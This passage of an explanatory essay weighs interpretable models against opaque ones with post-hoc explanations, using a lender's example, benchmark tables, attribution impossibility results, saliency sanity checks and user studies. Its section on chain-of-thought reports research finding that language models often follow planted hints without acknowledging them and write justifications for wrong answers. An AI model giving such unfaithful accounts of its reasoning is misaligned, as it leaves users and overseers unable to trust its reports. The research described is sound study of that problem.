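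and the leaderboard reports the average over datasets. When there are two classes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. On BeyondArena's classification datasets, improvability was 9.7% for Kumo-Tabular and 31.0% for the linear entry. Suppose the best model on some dataset had an AUC of 0.900, and so an error of 0.100. A model with an improvability of 31.0% would have an error of 0.100/0.690, or 0.145, and an AUC of 0.855. Kumo-Tabular's AUC would be 0.889. Given one random defaulter and one random borrower who repaid, Kumo-Tabular would rank them correctly about 89 times in 100 and the linear model about 86 times.

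This gap measures the performance lost by using a linear model, which is not the most accurate kind of interpretable model. TabArena allows a better comparison because it includes EBMs. The table shows selected results for its 38 classification datasets in October 2026. Each entry except the two pretrained models combines several tuned versions of the same method. The last column uses the conversion above, so its AUCs illustrate the size of the gaps and were not measured.

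| Model | Type | Elo | Improvability | AUC if the best model has 0.900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-2 | Opaque, pretrained | 1,929 | 4.1% | 0.896 |
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque, pretrained | 1,920 | 5.7% | 0.894 |
| LightGBM | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,416 | 19.3% | 0.876 |
| XGBoost | Opaque, boosted trees | 1,365 | 20.1% | 0.875 |
| EBM | Interpretable, GAM | 1,302 | 22.1% | 0.872 |
| Random forest | Opaque, trees | 1,185 | 25.0% | 0.867 |
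| Linear | Interpretable | 1,070 | 32.1% | 0.853 |

Elo scores on TabArena and BeyondArena are not comparable, because TabArena assigns a rating of 1,000 to a default random forest, while BeyondArena assigns it to default XGBoost.

The EBM's results support both sides of the debate. It would be expected to lose to XGBoost on 59% of datasets, but only by about 0.3 AUC points in the illustration, which means XGBoost would correctly rank about three more of every 1,000 pairs of borrowers. The EBM beats the random forest, the opaque method that Breiman used to argue for the trade-off, but it would lose to LimiX-2 about 97% of the time, by about 2.4 points. Someone who compared EBMs only with boosted trees could reasonably call the accuracy trade-off negligible. That claim is harder to make about the pretrained models, although 2.4 points is much less than a 97% loss rate might suggest.

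The gap has grown quickly. When TabArena launched in 2025, the best EBM entry had an improvability of 14.4% over all 51 datasets, and by October 2026 it was 20.6%. It rose because the lowest error on each dataset fell as new models joined, not because EBMs got worse. Some of the change is probably luck, because the best of 99 entries will tend to have a lower error than the best of the original 44 even if the new ones are no better on average. Still, studies from before 2025 are out of date as evidence about the best opaque models.

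The EBM came closer to the best model in regression than in classification, but it was further behind XGBoost. Its improvability was 16.4%, compared with 11.1% for XGBoost and 0.7% for Kumo-Tabular. TabArena has only 13 regression datasets, so these results are less certain. The benchmark measures regression error as the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical size of a prediction error. If the best model's predictions of house prices were typically off by $10,000, Kumo-Tabular's would be off by about $10,100, XGBoost's by $11,200, the EBM's by $12,000 and the linear model's by $16,300.

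The EBM's structure is one likely reason for its losses. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that GAMs lose performance when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs, though they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. If a missed payment matters only for borrowers who have high debts and have recently changed jobs, a sum of separate curves cannot express that, and adding terms for pairs of inputs only partly helps.

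### Averages and individual datasets

An average can hide datasets on which a simple model does very well. On BeyondArena's classification datasets, the best linear entry and the best random forest entry had similar average ranks of 29.4 and 28.9 among the 41 entries. Their harmonic mean ranks, which give much more weight to high placings, were 16.6 and 22.0. The linear model must therefore have placed near both the top and the bottom more often than the random forest. A lender whose data resembles the datasets on which the linear model did well might lose no accuracy by using it.

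The theory of Rashomon sets suggests that interpretable models are more likely to match opaque ones on noisy data, because many models then do about equally well. The leaderboards do not sort datasets by noise, so their averages cannot test this prediction. The pretrained models may also have less of an advantage on noisy data because of how they are trained. Before training their own, Cheng and colleagues removed artificial tables in which the inputs did not predict the outcome well enough. They acknowledge that this may make the model less accurate on real data with weak signals, which loan records often have.

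Results also depend on the type of test. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* reported that pretrained models were significantly better than all other models on half of the datasets and at least matched the best of them on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and when the test cases came from new groups, such as unfamiliar hospitals. But the models that beat them in those cases were mostly boosted trees and conventional neural networks, which are also opaque.

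### Which models count as interpretable

The accuracy trade-off can look large or small depending on which models researchers count as interpretable. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) compare three opaque models, two familiar interpretable ones and their own design, XNNTab, on seven datasets. They measure performance by macro F1. For each class, F1 combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the cases assigned to that class that belong there. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over the classes, and a perfect score is 1.

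| Dataset | Best opaque model | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Churn (bank customers) | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| Credit | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| Spam | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| Forest cover | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| Gestures | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| Cars | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

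If only logistic regression counts as interpretable, the opaque models are ahead by an average of 24.7 points (hundredths of F1). If decision trees also count, and we take the better of the two on each dataset, the gap falls to 6.1 points. Including XNNTab reduces it to 1.9. The first figure probably overstates how far linear models fall behind. Logistic regression did so badly on the cars data, where every input is a category, that the researchers' coding of those categories may be partly to blame.

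On the credit data, logistic regression did better than two of the three opaque models and was only 1.5 points behind XGBoost. With 1,000 borrowers, that difference could easily be due to chance. The result agrees with Rudin's view of credit data, and it comes from researchers who were trying to show the limits of simple models.

Whether XNNTab belongs in the comparison is debatable. It starts as an ordinary neural network. A second network re-expresses its internal signals as a larger set of features, most of which are inactive in any one case. The prediction is a weighted sum of those features. Finally, a separate program searches for a short rule describing the cases that strongly activate each feature. One such rule for the income data is "unmarried, aged 37 or under, and below a certain level of education".

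The weighted sum is easy to follow, but the rules only approximately describe the features that go into it. That income rule covers 61% of the training cases that strongly activate its feature, and another rule covers 24% for its own. Some features have no rule, though the model still uses them. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and not always complete. They call the model fully interpretable, but it fits better between the two categories, as an opaque network with a partial post-hoc explanation. To follow a single decision, a reader would have to consider an average of 19 active features for credit and 115 for forest cover.

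EBMs raise a milder version of the same problem. One of TabArena's datasets has more than 1,700 columns, and nobody could keep that many curves in mind. The leaderboard's EBM entries also average the predictions of several EBMs, and an average of their predicted probabilities is generally not a GAM. This averaging seems to affect performance less than the choice of model does. With default settings, and so without combining EBMs that have different settings, the EBM's improvability in classification was 23.6% instead of 22.1%, though even that entry averaged eight versions trained on overlapping parts of the data.

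### Images and language

Images and text are difficult partly because of their inputs. A single pixel, unlike a variable such as debt, means nothing on its own, so a curve for each pixel would be neither accurate nor informative. A model first has to build useful features, such as edges, wings or the topic of a sentence, and large neural networks do this far better than any other method. They have the best results on all the major benchmarks for images and language.

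*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin et al., 2021) argues that interpretable neural networks could solve even the most difficult problems in computer vision. The bird classifier in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li et al., 2019) is a good test of this argument. It compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues built versions of it on several standard image networks and compared each with the unmodified network. The interpretable versions were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 79.2% on one network and rose from 74.6% to 76.1% on another.

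The interpretable design therefore lost little accuracy on this task. But its lower layers are the same as in the opaque network, and they determine which image parts count as similar. A user can see that the model matched a bird's head to a sparrow's head, but not how it measured the resemblance. Sorting bird photographs into 200 species is also a much narrower task than those current image models perform.

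Concept-based language models use a similar design. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) added a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, such as "engaging plot" for film reviews. The model then classifies a text by a weighted sum of these concept scores. It was about as accurate as ordinary language models, and sometimes more accurate. Here too, people cannot follow how the large network calculates the concept scores. Writing text was harder to make interpretable, because no list of concepts covers everything a model needs to choose the next word. The version that writes text therefore also has unnamed units that carry whatever the named concepts leave out.

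OpenAI tried to make the network's internal calculations readable as well. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance on a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. What remained was small enough for people to trace step by step. The parts needed for such tasks were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

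The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. At a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Leading language models have many thousands of times more. The parts the researchers traced also explain only a few simple behaviours, so even these small models are not interpretable as a whole.

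### How often opaque models are more accurate, and by how much

The claim that opaque models are "often more accurate" is true of most kinds of data, but the size of the advantage varies enormously.

| Data and task | Interpretable model | How often the best opaque model wins | Typical advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy records of people, such as credit | Short rules, small trees, logistic regression | Not reliably | 0 to 2 points |
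| Tables, predicting a category | EBM | About 97% of datasets | About 2 AUC points (XGBoost leads the EBM by only 0.3) |
| Tables, predicting a number | EBM | Nearly always | EBM's errors about 20% larger |
| Photographs of birds | Network that compares image parts | Usually | Up to 3.5 points |
| Writing text | Weight-sparse language model | Always | 100 to 1,000 times less computing power for the same ability |

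The evidence in the first row is the weakest, since it comes from a few datasets, two of which Rudin chose as examples. A leaderboard that included EBMs and short trees and reported results separately for noisy datasets would test the claim much better. Until one exists, the lender has good reason to train both an EBM and a pretrained model on its own loans. If the EBM ranks borrowers almost as well, the lender can use it. If it is two points behind, the lender has to decide whether more accurate lending justifies using a model that neither its clerks nor its applicants can follow.

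No interpretable model can yet replace the opaque ones for writing text. People who want to understand a leading language model therefore have to rely on post-hoc explanations, whether or not they think interpretable models are less accurate in lending.

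## Tests of explanation methods against the models they explain

An explanation that misdescribes a model cannot help anyone understand it. Rudin argues that every simple explanation of an opaque model is wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She adds that an explanation agreeing with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that nobody can trust it without knowing which people those are.

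The lender can check whether the trees and a simpler stand-in give the same prediction for our refused applicant, but they might reach it in different ways. This is Rudin's stronger point. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret tool for estimating the risk of reoffending. The linear model used race as well as age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race at all. If risk falls with age along a curve, a straight line misses part of the effect, and the linear model can attribute that part to race because race is correlated with age. Rudin would call such stand-ins "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

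The argument does not apply to counterfactuals, because they cover only one decision, and it need not apply to broader statements about the same person. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that, with the rest of her record unchanged, its trees would refuse her at any debt above 33% of income. If the lender records debts in whole percentages up to 100, it can check this by running the trees 67 times. The statement is simple and perfectly faithful, but it could not replace the trees, because it covers only her. So a simple explanation of an opaque model has to either be wrong about some cases or leave most of them out. Leaving cases out does less harm, as long as readers don't mistake a fact about one applicant for a general rule.

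### Three answers for a model with two inputs

Even a statement about one decision needs a definition of what it measures. Suppose a model has two inputs, missed payment and high debt, each coded 1 if present and 0 if not, and it outputs 1, a refusal, only if both inputs are 1. Our applicant has both problems, so her case is (1,1). There are at least three ways to calculate how important each problem was, and they give different answers. The last column shows the answers for a model that refuses her if either problem is present.

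| Calculation for each input | Refuse only if both | Refuse if either |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from her file and see how far the output falls | 1 | 0 |
| Add it alone to a clean file and see how far the output rises | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, starting from a clean file | ½ | ½ |

The Shapley value averages each problem's contribution over the two orders in which the problems can be added to the file. The problem added second gets all the credit under the "both" model, and the problem added first gets it all under the "either" model, so each problem averages one half under each model.

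Each model can be stated in a sentence, and all six numbers are correct. The numbers differ because "importance" has several definitions. Removing a problem shows whether solving it alone would get the applicant the loan. Adding a problem to a clean file shows whether it would be enough for a refusal by itself. The Shapley value divides the refusal between the problems and shows neither of these things. It gives her debts one half under both models, although paying them off would get her the loan under one and change nothing under the other.

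The tie depends on using a clean file as the starting point. SHAP usually starts from the model's average output. If each problem independently affects half of all applicants, that average is 1/4 under the "both" model and 3/4 under the "either" model. Each problem's share of the refusal is then 3/8 under "both" and 1/8 under "either". Someone can use these shares to tell the two models apart only if they already know that the lender uses one of them.

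### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. They expected the methods to pick out the same top inputs, in the same order and with the same signs, but did not expect the numbers to match.

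The team then compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, and four methods based on the gradient, which measures how steeply the model's output changes with each input. On a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on data about criminal defendants, ten of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP ranked large patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods that ranked single pixels was 0.001.

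Some of this disagreement arises because the methods define importance differently, as it does with two inputs. "Gradient times input" multiplies each slope by the input's value, and Krishna and colleagues found that it consistently disagreed with the plain gradient on the defendants' data. The lender's scorecard shows how both methods can describe a model correctly and still disagree. Its slopes are −20 for missed payments, 3 for years in the job and −1 for debt, so the plain gradient ranks missed payments first and debt last. Our applicant's values are 1, 4 and 35, so multiplying gives −20, 12 and −35, which puts debt first.

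When explanation methods conflict, a data scientist could work out which one answers her question, but few people seem to do this. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Matching intuition is a poor standard because it favours explanations that hide a model's surprising behaviour. Of the 14 respondents who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 used arbitrary rules of thumb or did not know how to resolve them, which is the source of the study's best-known figure, 86%.

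Disagreement between explanation methods also lets people with something to hide choose which explanation to give. In a blog post about a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg, Jessica Hullman describes a lender that would rather not reveal why it refused someone, since applicants could use the real reason to change the result. The lender can pick whichever defensible method gives a convenient answer, and von Luxburg concluded that laws guaranteeing a right to explanation fail to account for this. Her objection is a good one against a law that requires only "an explanation", but it is weaker against a law that requires the lender to say how much a change in debt would have changed the score, because a regulator can check that by running the model.

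*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about them. This could spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be misleading.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated. Suppose debt and monthly repayments carry nearly the same information. The lender trains its model twice and gets two equally accurate versions, one relying more on debt and the other on repayments. A faithful ranking puts debt first for one version and repayments first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete one has to put one of the two inputs ahead, so a ranking that is both stable and complete is unfaithful to one version. An applicant who wants to know about the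 model that refused her doesn't need stability, but an analyst who wants to learn what matters for repayment in general does, and would do better to report a tie.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

However explainability is defined, a method is flawed if its explanations barely depend on the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a now-classic test for this flaw in saliency maps, which are heat maps of influential pixels. The researchers replaced the learned weights of trained networks, including one that recognised everyday objects, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

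Scrambling the network's layers changed the maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the last image-processing layer. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers the team scrambled. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. Integrated gradients adds up slopes along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the team had scrambled many layers, so someone judging by eye could have missed that the signs had changed enough to bring the correlation with the original map near zero.

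In another test, the team shuffled the training labels, so that the network could only memorise them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images and did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the strokes of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned what a zero looks like.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the case against guided backpropagation by finding that the results of the weight test depend on the images. Almost any map of a single digit on a black background will highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. The study instead used pictures with two objects and trained networks to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those it produced for a random network.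 The original test therefore showed that these maps could look convincing even without a trained model, but it did not show that they never carry information about the model.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a map is correct, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong, and nobody knows what the correct map is. Even a correct map shows only which parts of an image the network uses, not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same.

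### What a share of the credit cannot reveal

Applicants and engineers often want to know what would happen if an input changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that some popular methods cannot reliably answer this question. Their theorems cover all complete and linear methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the model's output minus its average output over some comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's share depends only on that input's function.

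The problem is easiest to see when debt is the only input. By completeness, its share must then equal the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose two lenders both score our applicant at 57 for debts of 35%, and both take off one point for each extra percent of debt near that level. The first lender's average score is 78, so debt gets a share of −21. The second lender gives very low scores to people with almost no debt, perhaps because they have no credit history, and its average is 50, so debt gets a share of +7. She might conclude from the second share that her debts are helping her, although cutting them to 32% would raise her score by three points at either lender.

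Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any share assigned to debt and any behaviour near the applicant, there is a model that has both, because one can change the model elsewhere until the average gives that share while leaving it unchanged near her. In the worst case, someone who sees only the share can therefore do no better than a coin toss at saying whether more debt raises or lowers the score. Their chance of recognising a model in which it raises the score and their chance of recognising one in which it lowers it add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin toss.

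The theorem assumes that the comparison group includes people who are not close to the applicant, which is nearly always true, and that the class of models is flexible enough to behave one way near her and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but scorecards do not, and for linear models most attribution methods give the right answer. Hullman reports a similar pattern from von Luxburg's talk. Shapley values recover a simple additive model exactly, but for a complex one they average over an enormous number of interactions. Attribution methods are therefore guaranteed to be correct mainly for models that are simple enough for people to read directly.

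A worst case might never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. They moved one input at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded which direction raised the output. Predictions of that direction based on SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, which makes sense because both describe the model near the case in question. On images, every method was close to guessing.

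These methods are commonly used for this kind of question. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend stating the question precisely and running the model enough times to answer it. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a 5% change in one input can move the output by 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By their formula, five runs at random points would detect such an effect 92% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when inputs change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten inputs. That is still feasible for a lender's model, but not for every pixel in a photograph.

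### Rebuilding a model from its explanations

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Selbæk and Hammer reason that if an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to rebuild the model's predictions from it. For SHAP, they calculate each input's share of the prediction for many training cases. For each input, such as debt, they sort the cases into 20 bands by its value and average its share within each band, which gives a curve. To predict a new case, they read each input's share off its curve and add up the shares. They fit nothing except the overall level, so a good score has to come from the explanation.

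They did the same with LIME and with two methods that produce curves directly. A partial dependence plot (PDP) shows the average prediction if everyone's debt were set to a given value. Accumulated local effects (ALE) builds its curve from small changes among people who already have similar debts. The tests used 13 real datasets and four kinds of opaque model. The table's middle column gives the share of variation in the opaque model's output that each rebuilt predictor reproduced on held-out cases. The last column gives the AUC for the real outcomes in the classification datasets.

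| Predictor | Opaque model's variation reproduced | AUC for real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four) | – | 0.917 |
| GAM trained on the outcomes | – | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 80% | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from PDP | 70% | 0.890 |
| Linear model trained on the outcomes | – | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 71% | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 54% | 0.845 |

When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values along each SHAP curve, SHAP's score fell from 0.80 to −0.42, much worse than predicting the model's average output every time. The intact curves therefore carry information about the model. LIME did badly partly because its effects were too small. After the researchers rescaled each curve to fit the model, LIME reproduced 76% of the variation and SHAP 82%.

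The AUC figures measure how well each model predicts outcomes, which is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The predictor rebuilt from SHAP achieves 95% of the opaque models' improvement over guessing (0.395 out of 0.417), but a plain linear model achieves 92% without explaining anything. The middle column is better evidence, and SHAP does not account for a fifth of the variation there.

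Selbæk and Hammer think their results count somewhat against Rudin, because the GAM is less accurate and someone who keeps the opaque model and adds SHAP learns nearly as much as they would from the GAM. But the same figures also support Rudin. The opaque model's extra 0.017 of AUC probably comes mostly from interactions between inputs, which curves for single inputs cannot show, so a lender using it would gain accuracy from the part of the model that its explanations leave out. With the GAM, the lender would lose that accuracy, but the curves would show the whole model exactly. Selbæk and Hammer accept that a fidelity score cannot settle the debate, since it does not measure whether people can audit or contest a decision.

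SHAP does well here but gave near-random results in Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments because the two studies test different uses of it. Selbæk and Hammer plot the SHAP values of hundreds of people against debt, which shows where the effect rises and falls. Bilodeau and colleagues test what one person can infer from her own SHAP value. An engineer who can see every applicant's values is therefore much better placed to understand the model than an applicant who receives only hers.

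The best method also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the inputs are independent, adding up PDP curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. On artificial data of this kind, SHAP did slightly worse than PDP. SHAP did best on the real datasets, where inputs are correlated. The researchers had dropped another dataset on which PDP failed so badly for one model that the result dominated the averages, so the table may overstate how well PDP performs.

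They also tested six measures of explanation quality by damaging explanations by known amounts and counting how often each measure rated the intact version as better, where chance is 50%. A measure called faithfulness correlation was right 98% of the time, and their own measure 97%. Another, infidelity, usually rated intact explanations above those with added noise, but it rated shuffled curves above intact ones in about two cases out of three. Two measures of how far an explanation concentrates on a few inputs were right only about a third of the time, because noise tends to exaggerate one input at the expense of the rest. More than half of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed claim to test faithfulness, but the reliability of those tests depends on which measures they used.

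### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step, in a text called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as input for what it writes next, so the text can be part of how the model reaches its answer, as MYCIN's rules were. For that reason it is not quite a post-hoc explanation, though it can also have no effect on the answer.

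*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers ordered the options in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. When this pattern led models to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks, and the models wrote detailed justifications for those answers. Models also sometimes make a mistake in a written calculation and then reach the right result without mentioning the correction.

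In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned this idea into a standard test. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged this. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint's influence 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

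Those rates do not hold for models in general. Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates also varied by kind of hint, and models acknowledged only 35.5% of those that made an answer look like their own earlier one. A rougher keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

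The newest follow-up, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), covers 30 models, ten of them versions of Claude. Anthropic had reported that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, which would make the test useless. The follow-up found that these models still use them, though less often than older models when the hint is wrong. All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes get a question right on a second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding such questions reduced the gap to 19 points.

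One possible reason for the rest is that a model can often find a genuine argument for a correct answer, while a wrong answer may have only the hint to support it. This would fit with *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), which notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. On easier questions, a model may reach its answer early and keep writing. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. It tests this directly by inserting errors into the reasoning and checking whether the text that follows changes.

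The percentages are less certain than the comparisons. The follow-up could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1. Another language model has to judge whether each piece of reasoning really relies on the hint, and the results vary with the judge. On the same transcripts, a recent version of Claude judged R1 far more faithful than an older version did, and the older version came close to Anthropic's figure. Nobody has a set of correct answers that would show which judge is right. For many of the newest models, the test measures only a summary of the reasoning, because companies don't release the full text.

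The test also detects only influences that researchers planted. If a language model assessed our applicant's loan file and wrote that her missed payment was the reason for its decision, there would be no planted hint to look for. The lender could still delete the missed payment, run the model several times and see whether the answer changed, as it could with the trees.

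## Experiments on whether explanations improve understanding

Suppose the lender explains its decision to the refused applicant, then asks her to rate from one to five how well she understands its model. Her rating measures felt understanding. If the lender instead describes another borrower and asks her to predict what score the model would give him, her answer measures tested understanding, which she needs to find a mistake or plan her next application.

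Researchers test people's understanding of a model in several ways. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given case. In counterfactual simulation, they see a case and its output, then predict what happens when part of the case changes. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses a variant in which people edit the case themselves to try to change the output. Other researchers ask people to spot the model's mistakes or to state its rule. Someone can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

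### House prices with the working visible

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side, most of them with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The model used either two or all eight, and the screen either showed its weights or hid them. The two-input model added $1,000 per square foot and $350,000 per bathroom. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly every apartment, so differences between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

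After practicing on ten apartments, people guessed what price the model would predict for new ones. Those who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed most accurately. Those who could see all eight weights of the larger model did worst, even compared with people who saw no weights. Although the larger model was linear, it may have confused people because it lowered the price for each extra room, to correct for the overlap between the number of rooms and the number of bedrooms.

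The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, with no adjustment for how unusual they were. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. For a less extreme apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price.

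A second experiment, with prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the visible weights no longer did any harm. In the fourth, some people were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who weren't warned, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, but there was no significant difference among those who were.

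Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers overloaded people, who then overlooked the strange apartment. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people guessed the model's price before giving their own, and those who could see the weights would have guessed a high figure. But the harm remained in the fourth experiment, which left out that guess, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation. Overload could explain why the warning helped, although the fourth experiment used only the two-input model, which gave people little to take in. Perhaps seeing how the model calculated a bad price made the price look justified, and a warning would help with that too.

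Showing two weights therefore helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting a serious error. The weights were very useful to the researchers, who could tell from the weight of $350,000 per bathroom which apartments the model would get wrong. The researchers had time to look for the model's weaknesses, while the participants were busy pricing apartments.

### Five ways of explaining an opaque model

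The apartment model could serve as its own explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested post-hoc explanations of neural networks, along with one network built to explain itself. The networks either classified film reviews as positive or negative or predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Thirty-two students, all with some training in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions of what the networks would do.

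Some earlier studies asked people to predict a model's output for the same case that the explanation described, which can reveal the answer. Hase and Bansal had students study 16 examples, predict the model's output for new cases, study the same examples with explanations, and then predict again. In a separate counterfactual test, students predicted the output for an altered case, first without and then with an explanation of the original. They chose cases so that knowing the correct answer would not help students predict the model's output.

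The study compared LIME with four other methods. Anchor finds a rule that almost guarantees the same output for similar cases. The prototype method compares a case with a stored example. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the output, and the composite method combines the other four. Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did".

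| Method | Gain, income records | Rating | Gain, film reviews | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 points | 5.4 | +1.0 points | 4.8 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | 5.0 | +1.7 | 3.9 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | 4.2 | +3.7 | 4.5 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | 4.6 | −1.9 | 3.9 |
| Composite | +0.3 | 5.1 | +3.8 | 4.5 |

Before seeing explanations, students answered correctly about 71% of the time on income records and 63% on reviews. The margins of error on the gains are about 9 to 13 points, so only LIME's gain on income records is clearly above zero. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test instead, prototypes improved counterfactual predictions by 9.5 points. Only these two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The evidence that the other methods fail is also weak, since the study could easily have missed a useful gain of five points.

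LIME had the highest average rating on both kinds of data, but it helped noticeably on only one. For film reviews, it added about one point to accuracy, yet a researcher who had collected only ratings would have recommended it. Higher ratings also did not reliably go with correct predictions. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

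In one case, an explanation was true but did not help students predict how the network would classify an altered review. The network had classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and Anchor identified that word as sufficient for the result. The altered review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary". The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so students could not use it to predict that the output would change.

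### How correct an explanation has to be

Tests of faithfulness would matter less if readers learned as much from a poor explanation as from a good one. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this with 200 online participants and a simulated AI that classified jagged curves by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys appeared elsewhere, so people needed a heat map to know where to look. The map highlighted either exactly the right stretch or a shifted region that only partly overlapped it. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

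| Overlap with the right stretch | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
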